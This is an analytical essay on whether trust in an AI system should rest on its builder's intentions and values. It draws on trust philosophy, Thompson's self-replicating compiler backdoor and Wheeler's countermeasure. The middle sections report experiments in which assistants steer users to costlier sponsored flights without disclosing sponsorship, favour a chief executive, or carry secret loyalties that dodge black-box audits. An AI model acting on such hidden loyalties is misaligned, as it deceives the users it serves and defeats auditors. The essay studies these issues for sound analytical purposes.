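# Whether trust in an AI system should depend on who built it and what they intend and value

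## What it means to trust an AI system

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to decide how far to trust it, and they disagree about what that trust should depend on. Some say it should depend on the builder, meaning the people and organisations that choose how to train the system and what it is for. Others would consider only how the system behaves, or only what someone independent of the builder can check.

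The disagreement has become more practical as AI systems have gone from answering questions to acting for people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. For example, a traveller might ask such an assistant to book her trip to a wedding abroad and give it her card details to pay with. She could lose money or miss the wedding, and she will probably never learn which other flights the assistant looked at.

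### Trust, reliance and confidence

A traveller whose AI assistant has booked ten trips without a mistake may let it book the eleventh unsupervised. She is then relying on the assistant, which means acting on a prediction of how it will behave, with no view of its motives. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in the same way. To trust someone or something is to rely on it while exposed to harm, in the belief that it is both able and disposed to do what one expects. If the traveller believes the assistant will keep looking for the trip that suits her even when another would earn somebody a commission, she has a belief about its disposition, and ten good bookings may not be much evidence for that belief.

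*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) takes another concept, confidence, from the philosophy of trust. Confidence means relying on people whose motives one does not know because outside rules and safeguards back that reliance. A hospital patient may know nothing of the doctor's motives and still believe in professional certification and the law. The traveller has confidence if she goes ahead because she expects her bank to refund a fraudulent charge and a court to hold the airline to its contract. On this account, the more evidence she has, the less she needs to trust. Manzini and colleagues also report an argument that guarantees are a better basis than trust wherever the other side may have competing interests, as a travel company may.

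Trustworthiness, the quality of deserving trust, is different from trust itself. An assistant's popularity does not show whether it deserves trust, and using an assistant does not prove that one trusts it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), on how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and allows that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a traveller whose employer books everything through one assistant has to rely on it even if they have little trust in it.

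In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) draws a different distinction, between interpersonal and social trust. People place interpersonal trust in friends, based more on who the friend is than on any particular act, and social trust in strangers they expect to behave reliably and predictably. Someone sending a parcel across town could ask a friend, relying on the friend's morals and reputation, or pay the post office, relying on laws and security technologies. Only the post office can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Social trust in this sense is close to confidence, since neither requires any knowledge of motives.

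Schneier complains that people confuse the two. They treat corporations as friends when corporations are services, and he expects them to do the same with AI, especially because it talks. He calls today's internet services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user but secretly work for their owners as well. He asks, as our traveller might, whether a chatbot recommended an airline because it was the best deal or because the AI company got a kickback. He proposes addressing the problem through law, which would also spare users some of the work of judging companies themselves.

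### The objection that machines have no motives

Some philosophers think that AI systems cannot be objects of trust at all. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument for this view, which it rejects. According to the argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or honours moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because the word does not apply to them, just as colours do not apply to numbers. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

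Much of this argument's appeal comes from the idea of betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier observed in 1986 that people can betray our trust but a collapsing stool cannot. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) makes the same point about robots: someone who doesn't consider a robot's intentions is treating it as a reliable tool, and so relies on it rather than trusting it. On this view, the traveller relies on the assistant, and if she trusts anyone, she trusts the people behind it. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the case for judging a system by its builder and, if anything, gives her more reason to consider the builder early on.

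Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, deny the first premise. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, even when we know it has no goodwill or character. For them, a trustworthy thing is one with a strong enough disposition to meet its obligations, and a machine gets its obligations from its functions. Its design function comes from what its designers intended. It may also have an etiological function, which is something beneficial that things of its kind have done in the past and that helps explain why they still exist. Where the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Their example is a cancer-detecting AI whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple tumours. It does everything its designers meant it to do but still falls short of trustworthiness, because recognising tumours is part of why such systems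 still exist.

On this account, a travel assistant designed to favour hotels that pay would be working as designed but failing at what travel assistants are for, which is a welcome result. But the account identifies functions by what has kept travel assistants in existence, and that is harder to specify. If hotel commissions fund the service, then steering customers towards those hotels is part of why the service exists, and the account seems to count steering among the assistant's proper functions. Simion and Kelp could answer that only benefits to users count (the knife in their example benefits the people who cut with it), but they would then need to justify that restriction. New kinds of AI system also have very little history from which to infer a function.

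Zanotti and colleagues grant that present AI systems have no motives, and ask what purpose the notion of trustworthy AI should serve. Accounts of trust that require motives exclude machines, while accounts that consider only performance hardly separate trust from reliance. One proposal of the second kind is that a doctor trusts a medical AI once she relies on it without checking up on it. Under either kind of account, people can ask only for reliability, and reliability in tests is not enough. Some skin-cancer algorithms, for example, have turned out to perform significantly worse on dark skin. Only one of the seven requirements in the European guidelines concerns technical robustness and safety, and the others include fairness, transparency and human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI systems. In both, someone vulnerable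 faces a risk, depends on the other party's reliability, and wants some further ethical assurance.

This is partly a proposal about how to use the word "trust". A critic like Metzinger could accept all the European requirements and call them something else. But it also shows that the extra ingredient in trusting a machine lies in choices people made, such as what data to use or whom to include in the tests. The dispute matters less to the traveller than it seems to, because an assistant can be disposed to favour one hotel over another without having any motive, and it is the disposition that costs her money.

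### How a builder shapes a model

A few technical terms help explain where such dispositions come from. A present-day assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. How it responds depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets these weights. A computer has the model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that uses examples or ratings chosen by the builder to give the model a manner and a set of priorities. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company running the assistant places before the user's messages, normally out of the user's sight. It does not change the weights. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour rule by rule, and *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser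 and Douglas, 2023) gives this as a reason to expect more surprises from such systems than from other software.

Two recent experiments show how much a system prompt can influence what a model recommends. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty-three models, and most of them recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative when the system prompt gently favoured the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten models with openly available weights and two older OpenAI models. The system prompt told each model that it was the booking assistant of a site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the more expensive flight in 47% of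 trials on average, with a range from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53%.

In one variant, the user asked outright to book with the airline that was not a sponsor. The open models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. Yet when the user in the Mumbai test first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the other two. Several of the twelve models are small or old, another language model did the grading, and there were only two flights to choose from, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest assistants now on sale. The finding more likely to apply to them is that a few lines of hidden text can make the same model work against the customer, and that the customer can reverse this with a short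 request.

The company that writes the system prompt need not be the company that trained the model. The traveller's assistant may have two builders in the sense used here, one that set the weights and one that decided what the product is for, and they may want different things. Some builders certainly have commercial reasons to want what she does not. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests advertisements on ChatGPT's free and "Go" tiers and keeps its other paid tiers free of them. Those advertisements appear below the answers, which is different from a sponsor buying the answer itself, and the flight experiments do not show that ChatGPT sells answers.

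### Two targets and two respects

Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google when they wrote, distinguish trust in an AI assistant from trust in its developer, their word for the builder. A user can trust either one's competence, meaning that it has the skills the job needs, or its alignment, meaning that it fits her values and interests. For the traveller, the four combinations are as follows.

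| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | Can it find the right flight, read the fare rules and pay once rather than twice? | Does it look for the trip she wants, by her order of priorities? |
| **Developer** | Can the company build and test an assistant that handles dates, fares and card details safely? | Does the company want the assistant to serve her, even when a hotel would pay for preference? |

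The cells in the scheme depend on each other, because an assistant will serve the traveller's interests only if its developer is both able and willing to make it do so. An expensive booking can therefore have different causes. The company may have wanted to serve her and failed, because the assistant learned in training to favour whatever closes a booking fastest. This is misalignment in the usual sense, where a system behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Or the company may have set out to sell placements and succeeded. Manzini and colleagues describe a user in this second situation, who thinks of the assistant as a friend that books holidays to her taste, although it is designed to favour companies that have paid for access to her. Better engineering would help the traveller only in the first case, though she overpays in both.

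*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) reports Malle and Ullman's finding that everyday talk of trust divides into performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People dealing with machines tend to care about performance, which would leave alignment neglected. Manzini and colleagues worry instead that an assistant with a friendly, human manner will lead users to assume it is on their side. Both could be true of the same person, who might carefully check the dates an assistant booked but never ask why it chose that hotel.

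A developer's alignment with its users' interests is the hardest part of trustworthiness to judge from outside. Companies have a reason to please their users, who might otherwise leave, but they also want profit, and they know far more than users do about what the product optimises for. Duenser and Douglas point out that people may distrust a company's values and still use its technology because it has worked well so far, because the company has to follow regulations, or because they have little choice.

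### Trust by proxy

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that if the traveller trusts the assistant because she trusts the company, she is really trusting people, with the machine as an intermediary. They define trust in an AI model as the belief that it can keep to a stated or implied contract, such as booking the cheapest flight that arrives by Friday, together with acceptance of the risk that it will not. The trust is warranted if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring the trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring the trust again. If the trust does not change, it was not warranted.

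They call trust that comes from an opinion of the developer "interpersonal trust by proxy". Such trust can be natural. They think it likely, for example, that people who suffer discrimination have more reason to trust AI tools from teams that represent them. But it falls outside their definition of trust in AI, and they call the question of whether it is warranted "ill-defined". They report that sociologists count trust between people as justified if nobody betrays it, which depends partly on chance, since a willing and able friend may catch a cold and let you down.

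If they are right, someone who trusts an assistant because of who built it has to justify that trust by the standards we apply to people, such as their incentives and past conduct. The assistant's test scores cannot show that the company means well. Such trust is also dangerous, because if the company replaced the assistant overnight with a worse one under the same name, a traveller who trusted it only because of the company would feel as safe as before. Her trust would depend on the product's quality only as far as the builder's intentions and values govern what the product does, and we need evidence to know whether they do.

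The traveller can still ask whether her trust in the company is reasonable. She must decide before she knows whether anyone will betray her, so she cannot use a definition that depends on the outcome. Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when the available evidence gives good reason for it, and that standard applies to a developer as well as to an assistant. It is less clear whether "interpersonal" is the right word when the builder is a corporation. Schneier would say that it is not, and that she is making the mistake he warns against if she thinks of the company as a well-meaning person. She might reply that particular people run the company and that she can know something about how they have behaved. If that reply fails, she has confidence in the laws that bind the company, not interpersonal trust.

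### Three grounds for trust

The traveller can base her trust on three kinds of evidence. Builder-based trust rests on what she knows of the builder's identity, its intentions (what it wants this assistant to do, and for whom) and its values (the lasting priorities that determine what it does when its aims conflict, as when a hotel offers money). Behaviour-based trust rests on the assistant's test results and its record in use, including her own ten trips. Verification-based trust rests on checks of the assistant, or of how the builder made it, that do not depend on the builder's word, such as an outside auditor's reading of the system prompt. Even then she still has to trust people. As Jacovi and colleagues note, when a user relies on an expert's opinion of a model, what makes the expert trustworthy is a question of interpersonal trust.

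## The argument for judging an AI system by its builder

The traveller's ten good bookings fit an assistant that always looks for her best trip. They fit equally well an assistant that does so until a hotel pays enough. If she cannot tell these apart by using the assistant, it seems reasonable for her to ask who made it and what they wanted from it. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Builders shape what an AI system is disposed to do.
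2. Outsiders cannot discover all of those dispositions from the system's behaviour or its code.
3. Builders' interests can differ from users' interests.
4. Builders' intentions and values are evidence of the dispositions that outsiders cannot see.
5. So trust in the system should depend on the builder's intentions and values.

### What the premises require

Premise 1 requires a builder's influence on a model to roughly follow the builder's aims, so that a company that wants an honest assistant is more likely to end up with one. The link can be loose, but if training did not tend to produce what builders want, the traveller could not learn anything about her assistant from its builder's aims. Misalignment is therefore a problem for the premise, and so are dispositions that nobody chose. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) varied two sentences in the system prompts of eight leading models, which told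 each model whether it reported to a company's chief executive, its board or an external auditor. The results suggest that models that reported to the chief executive gave advice that leaned towards the chief executive's personal interests, though nobody had told them to favour anyone. A company could easily write such a prompt without wanting that result.

Outsiders can learn a great deal from tests, and premise 2 requires only that they miss some dispositions that matter to users. Hidden loyalties are the clearest case. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective in the model that favours a specific actor and becomes active under a private condition, so an auditor who never triggers the condition may see nothing unusual. Reading the code also helps little because, as Schneier points out, machine-learning systems do not have source code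 in the way conventional software does. Premise 2 could be true now and false in ten years, since what outsiders can detect depends on their tools.

Premise 3 requires only a possible conflict. A builder may mean well by its users and still need money from someone else. In *Can We Build Trustworthy AI?*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) argue that Google degraded its search engine as it came to depend on advertising, and that Amazon's marketplace filled up with poor products whose sellers had paid for prominence. AI companies now face a similar choice. By March 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its advertising in ChatGPT to all free and low-cost users in the United States. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for an advertising industry body, Jason Snyder reports that OpenAI's biggest competitors responded by presenting themselves as free of advertising, including in Super Bowl commercials.

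The law forbids a human agent from gaining secret benefits while acting for someone else. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that an AI agent seems to be allowed to benefit in secret when a platform's system prompt tells it to favour certain sellers. The paper also describes published principles under which a model obeys the platform first, then the developer, and then the user.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. Premise 1 supplies the necessary connection between the builder's intentions and the system's hidden dispositions, but outsiders must also be able to learn about the intentions more easily than about the dispositions. Otherwise the argument replaces one unknown with another. A company's published principles are the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest. OpenAI's advertising principles promise to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. CIPPIC,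 a Canadian internet-law clinic, contrasts this promise with a cynic's view that the company will optimise for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user. A company that intended to do that would publish the same promise, so the promise is little help in telling sincere companies from insincere ones. Commitments that outsiders can check are better evidence, and Schneier and Sanders (2026) say in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that AI companies will need to make such commitments if they want people to keep paying for premium services.

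People may also judge a builder by its system. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, asked participants how far they agreed that the system they had used "was developed with good intentions". Participants who knew nothing else about its makers could only guess from how the system had behaved, so their guesses can't serve as separate evidence about the system.

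### Three strengths of the conclusion

The conclusion leaves open how much trust should depend on the builder. On the strongest reading, nobody should trust an AI system without knowing who made it and what they value. On a more moderate reading, knowledge of the builder is one kind of evidence to weigh alongside test results and audits. On the weakest reading, the builder matters only for what users cannot check about the system.

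The four premises do not establish the strongest reading. They imply that the builder's values are useful evidence about something important, but not that this evidence is indispensable. That would require a further premise, that nothing else could make up for not knowing the builder, and this seems false. If an engineer could establish that the assistant ignores commissions, the traveller would have what she needs even if the company were anonymous.

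Most of the usual objections are reasons not to require knowledge of the builder before trusting a system. Users have no time to investigate every company, and large companies may not have a single set of values. Well-meaning builders sometimes make bad systems, and greedy ones sometimes make good systems because good systems sell. But knowledge of the builder can still be useful to someone who has it. A patient who cannot research every doctor should still take notice on learning that one of them owns shares in the company that makes a drug he prescribes.

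Two other objections, if correct, would defeat even the weakest reading. Premise 1 would fail if builders' aims had no bearing on what their models do, and premise 4 would fail if outsiders could learn nothing about those aims.

The moderate and weakest readings differ less than they seem to. If the traveller has complete proof that her assistant ignores commissions, she learns nothing more about that disposition from the company's attitude to commissions. If her proof is incomplete, she should consider the company on either reading. In practice the readings differ mainly over where to start, since someone who holds the weakest reading will check whatever she can before asking about the builder.

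### Thompson's compiler

The argument predates today's AI. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his published Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson (1984) considered how far to trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, or hidden malicious functions. The subtitle suggests an answer: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs and that hardly anyone reads. The compiler is also an executable, and its own source code has to be compiled too, often by an earlier version of the same compiler.

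Thompson altered the source code of the compiler for the C programming language so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a backdoor that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have become suspicious, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. He compiled the altered source code, installed the resulting executable, and removed the alterations from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but the altered compiler still inserted both alterations into every new compiler it built from that source.

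Even the most careful reading of the source code would not have revealed this. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and he warned about companies that employ people like him.

For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Russ Cox (2023) got the original code from Thompson and ran it. The code, 99 lines plus a 20-line script, dates from no later than June 1975. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, to get the altered compiler, and accounts conflict on whether the group noticed. Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, writes that it never did. Thompson said in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. Cox compared many accounts and concludes that the group realised something was wrong because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, which Thompson attributed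 to a bug. If so, the compiler's behaviour did give the attack away, but only because of a bug that is absent from the surviving version.

Thompson's experiment strongly supports premise 2, at least for ordinary software, but it supports premise 4 much less. Thompson does not explain how anyone could tell which authors to trust, and his own case is awkward for his suggestion. The other group had taken the compiler from a distinguished colleague at the same company, and knowing who wrote it would probably have made them less suspicious. Perhaps they would even have been right to trust him in a broader sense, since he kept the experiment under control and, by every account that Cox accepts, the compiler never spread beyond that group.

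### Wheeler's second compiler

For years, many people in computer security believed nobody could detect a successful attack of this kind. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler (2009) showed how to detect one, developing an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998.

The method is easiest to follow when the suspect compiler, A, is supposed to have compiled itself from its published source code, S. The check uses another compiler, T, from a different origin.

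1. Translate S with T, which produces a new compiler, B.
2. Translate S with B, which produces another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will normally look very different from A, because different compilers turn the same source code into different machine instructions. But if A and B are both faithful translations of S, they must produce the same output from the same input. A is supposed to be what a faithful translation of S produces when it compiles S. C is what B produced from S, so C should match A exactly. If A contains a self-copying backdoor and T does not, A and C will not match. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and most compilers do or can be made to. Wheeler proved the result formally and tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

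T can be malicious, as long as its malice does not affect this comparison. An attacker can defeat the check by putting the same subversion into A and T, but usually will not know in advance which compiler the defender will use as T. The defender can choose T after the attack, repeat the check with several other compilers, or write a new one and keep it secret. Instead of trusting one author, the defender therefore makes the weaker assumption that the makers of two compilers did not collude and that nobody else corrupted both in the same way.

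Wheeler disagrees with Thompson's moral on his web page about the dissertation, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He argues that everyone in a modern society has to trust other people, and that the real problem was that nobody had a practical way to check independently what they were trusting. In a mailing-list exchange about the dissertation, Gadi Evron (2009) objected that one could keep asking about trust beyond the compiler until "you take something on blind faith". Wheeler answered that the check can cover other components if one counts them as part of the "compiler". A defender must still take something beyond those components on faith, but may not need much faith after making several independent checks.

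Passing the check proves that a compiler's source code accurately describes its executable, but someone still has to read the source code to judge whether the compiler is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that, as people discovered in 2016, was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. His method would not typically detect that.

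This limit matters more for AI. The method is valuable because it ties the executable to source code that people can read. A language model's weights are its nearest equivalent to an executable, but no readable source code sets out what they will make the model do. If someone repeated the training and got exactly the same weights, they would know that the builder had described the training honestly, but they would not know all the dispositions it had produced. So Thompson's problem is harder for AI than for compilers, and his suggestion about trusting the people who wrote the software is more tempting.

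### Provenance and double agents

Schneier and Nathan Sanders make the modern argument most directly. In a 2023 essay, they say that the problem with AI assistants is who owns them, and urge people to question the motives and incentives behind these tools. In *Trust Issues* (2024), they compare AI assistants to human ones, and say that nobody would hire even a very clever person for important tasks without trusting them. OpenAI's models had improved from about 30% to 78% on a test of scientific reasoning in roughly two years, but such scores cannot show whose side an assistant is on. For that, they think, where a model comes from matters most, because a handful of companies decide, in secret and for their own benefit, how to train the best-known models, what values to give them and even what questions they may answer.

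They use "provenance" to mean who controls the technology now, not its distant origins. In the same essay they reject the idea that early military funding has permanently tainted AI, and point out that the internet also began as a military project. This is a useful correction to careless versions of the argument, which infer too quickly that a product is untrustworthy because its founder or funder is unattractive. It also means that what people know about a builder can go out of date.

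They would like more models from outside the large companies, such as BLOOM, which a research collaboration built with freely licensed data and code, and SEA-LION, which the government of Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. But governments have interests too, so a user who moves from a company's model to a government's still has to ask what the builder wants, though she may prefer the government's aims.

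Schneier's "double agents" are part of the same argument. *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (Schneier, 2023) had already used the phrase for internet services, and by 2025 he had three reasons to expect worse from AI. People will talk to these systems, and conversation makes it easier to conceal an agenda. The systems will be powerful, and people may have no real alternative to relying on them. They will be intimate, because a personal assistant needs to know far more about its user than a search engine does. He concludes that trustworthy AI requires trustworthy controllers.

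This is too strong as a strict requirement. A greedy company might build an honest assistant because its customers would otherwise leave or because a court would fine it. Schneier could accept this, since he describes corporations as "precisely as immoral as they can get away with" and looks to regulation for a remedy. On that view, a trustworthy controller is mostly a company under enough constraint, and its private values matter little. He gives strong reasons to believe premises 1 and 3, but someone who agrees with him should probably spend less time looking for a company with good values and more time finding out what would stop any company from betraying her.

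### Why power and autonomy raise the stakes

If the traveller's assistant only recommends hotels, a hidden preference for one of them may do her little harm, because she can check the price before she pays. If it also has her card details, it can book that hotel before she sees anything. Manzini and colleagues note that an assistant carrying out a long sequence of actions may cause an accident if it cannot perform every one of them safely. A disloyal assistant may likewise harm the traveller through a single biased step out of fifty.

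A hidden loyalty is more dangerous in a system that can cause greater losses, even if it is no more likely there. A 1% chance might be acceptable in a hotel assistant but unacceptable in a system that controls a bank's payments. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that developers keep control of an assistant's behaviour, persona and memory while users grow vulnerable and come to rely on it. So what the builder will want later matters, as well as what it wanted at the start.

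But higher stakes make every kind of evidence more valuable, and an audit may be a better use of the traveller's effort than research into the company. Autonomy may also weaken premise 1, because it leaves more room for misalignment. Users may therefore have the most reason to ask about the builder when the builder has the least control over what the system does.

### A friend's assistant and a rival's

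Suppose the traveller now runs a small travel agency and is choosing between two AI assistants to manage its accounts and customer lists. A friend built one, and a rival agency built the other. She gives both the same thousand tasks, and they respond identically. Should she trust them equally?

Someone who considers only behaviour has to say yes. Most people would probably say no, and a simple calculation supports them. Let *p* be the probability, before any testing, that an assistant has a hidden disposition to work against her. Say *p* is 2% for her friend's assistant and 30% for the rival's. A loyal assistant always passes her tests, and a disloyal one passes 90% of the time, because its disloyalty appears only in rare conditions. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that an assistant is disloyal even though it passed:

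*P*(disloyal, given a pass) = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 1 − *p*)

This comes to about 1.8% for the friend's assistant and 28% for the rival's. The tests have hardly changed her estimates, and nearly all the difference comes from what she knows about the builders. If she had much better tests, which a disloyal assistant would pass only 1% of the time, these would fall to about 0.02% and 0.4%. She would still have slightly more reason to worry about the rival's assistant, but she might reasonably choose it if it were cheaper. The numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers the builder matters less as the tests improve.

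If "identically" means that the two assistants would behave the same in every possible situation, including those she did not test, then they have the same dispositions, and who built which makes no difference to her safety. She might even discover that they are the same file. If her friend and the rival had worked separately, the match would be reassuring about the rival's assistant, for much the same reason that a match is reassuring in Wheeler's method. But if her friend had copied the rival's model, she should worry about both assistants.

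Identical assistants may not stay identical, because a builder who keeps control can change its assistant after release. The rival could send out an update next month that copies her customer list. Her friend could too, but she has reason to think he won't. If she ran the file on her own computer and refused all updates, this reason for preferring her friend's assistant would disappear. Her friend might also lose the list by accident, even though he means well. The 2% covers only disloyalty, so she would need a separate estimate for mistakes.

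Her preference for the friend's assistant depends on the gap between 2% and 30%, which is justified only if a builder's hostile aims tend to end up in the model. A rival who tried and failed to make an assistant disloyal might have built one as harmless as her friend's.

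## How far an AI system takes on its builder's values

Builders may fail to produce the assistant they want, whether they are friends trying to make it loyal or rivals trying to make it disloyal. They have several ways to shape a model on purpose, but they also shape it by accident, and outsiders can't always tell which effects were intended.

### Four channels of influence

Builders first choose the text that the model learns to predict, deciding which languages to include, which websites to leave out, and how much code or fiction to add. These choices are deliberate, but few are about values. A company that collects mostly English text because English is plentiful will also collect whatever opinions are common among people who write in English. Training on this text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Desired behaviors*, an article on how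 machine-learning researchers came to write about ethics, quotes the usual explanation that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Builders therefore add further stages, which they call post-training, to turn the base model into an assistant.

Much of post-training relies on human feedback. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same request and paid raters say which they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The company gives the raters guidelines that reflect its intentions, but the raters' own tastes can also affect their choices. *Personality testing of large language models* reports a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models leaned towards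 the liberal views of more educated and wealthier Americans, most strongly in models tuned on human feedback. The companies may have intended this, or it may have come from whom they hired or from politeness rules that had nothing to do with politics.

Some builders also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, another large AI company, calls its own a constitution. Such a document affects a model only when someone uses it in training. In one method, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choices replace some of the raters' preferences. Written documents are the most explicit way for builders to pass on their values, since anyone can read what the builder says it wants. But words like "helpful" and "harmless" are open to wide interpretation, and in this method another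 model does some of the interpreting.

Finally, builders add instructions after training, in the system prompt. A company can change these in minutes, and the flight experiments showed that a few lines can make a model act against its user's interests. Of the ways builders shape a model, this one produces results closest to what they intend, but even here a sentence can have effects its writer did not intend. For example, models gave advice that favoured a chief executive merely because they reported to him.

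Training data can pass on traits that nobody can see in it, so nobody can choose or reject them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training that made it misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder), and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. A company that trains a new model on an old one's output could therefore pass on a fault it had never noticed, even if the data looked harmless to everyone who checked it.

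### Do models share their creators' ideology?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether builders' views end up in their models, reported in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In November and December 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. They used plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how the writer seemed to feel about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They labelled the figures with 61 political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and compared the average ratings.

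American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and centralised authority. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to economic planners than the others were, and Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to advocates of sustainability and of disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu is aiming at the Chinese market and Alibaba at an international one.

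Language explains part of the differences in ratings. The same model gave different ratings in different languages, and the comparison between American and Chinese models varies both the language and the maker. But Gemini and Grok both answered in English, so language cannot explain the gap between them.

Training data might explain the differences. A model that supports only Russian and English, like YandexGPT, has probably learned from a larger share of Russian text than a model that supports all six languages. Buyl and colleagues concluded in their 2024 preprint of the same title, and again in the published version, that the differences come from design choices as well as from the texts available in each language. But those design choices may include which texts to train on, so this conclusion does not rule out data as the explanation. In the published version, they also say that a maker's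 region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules together, and that these are hard to separate. They did not set out to identify causes in either version.

The evidence about intention is weaker than the study's title suggests, because the study records only the models' ratings and where their makers are based, not what any creator believes. I doubt many people would have predicted from the companies' reputations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would resemble Grok, or that Meta's would resemble Google's, though Grok's own position may not surprise somebody who knows Musk's politics. The best evidence for intention probably comes from only one of the 19 models, a German one called Teuken. Its makers had said beforehand that they wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and its French and Spanish answers stood out at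 the progressive, pluralist end of the range.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to separate the effect of the original training data from the effect of what builders do later. They tested seven small models with openly available weights (four Chinese, two American and one French) before and after post-training, using short stories about two countries. In one story, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says the aircraft made a navigation error, while B says it entered deliberately. The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied which countries filled the two roles and which was named first, and kept the 31 stories on which models gave reasonably consistent answers.

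Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction one would guess from the maker's country, the Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Qwen changed most, from about evenly split to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. Any Chinese text Qwen's base model had learned from was not enough to produce that preference in this test.

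The evidence for a pattern across companies is much weaker than the result for Qwen. If each model had moved at random, at least six of the seven would have moved in the same direction, towards their makers or away from them, about one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of each move gives stronger evidence (*p* = 0.032), but seven models is a very small sample, and all of them are tiny compared with the assistants now on sale. Only Qwen ended up clearly on its maker's side. Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved away from its maker's side. A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect, so post-training might partly reveal a preference rather than create one.

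Language also mattered here. The French model, Mistral, sided against France in English, at odds of about 4 to 1, and with France in French, at about 1.6 to 1. The English figure is shaky, because in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers combined.

Bladon and Bent are more careful about intention in their text than in their title. They cannot tell whether any company aimed for a national preference or got one as a by-product of training for something else, such as politeness or a readiness to refuse. "The humans" are responsible in either case, but only an intended preference would show that a model takes on what its builder wants.

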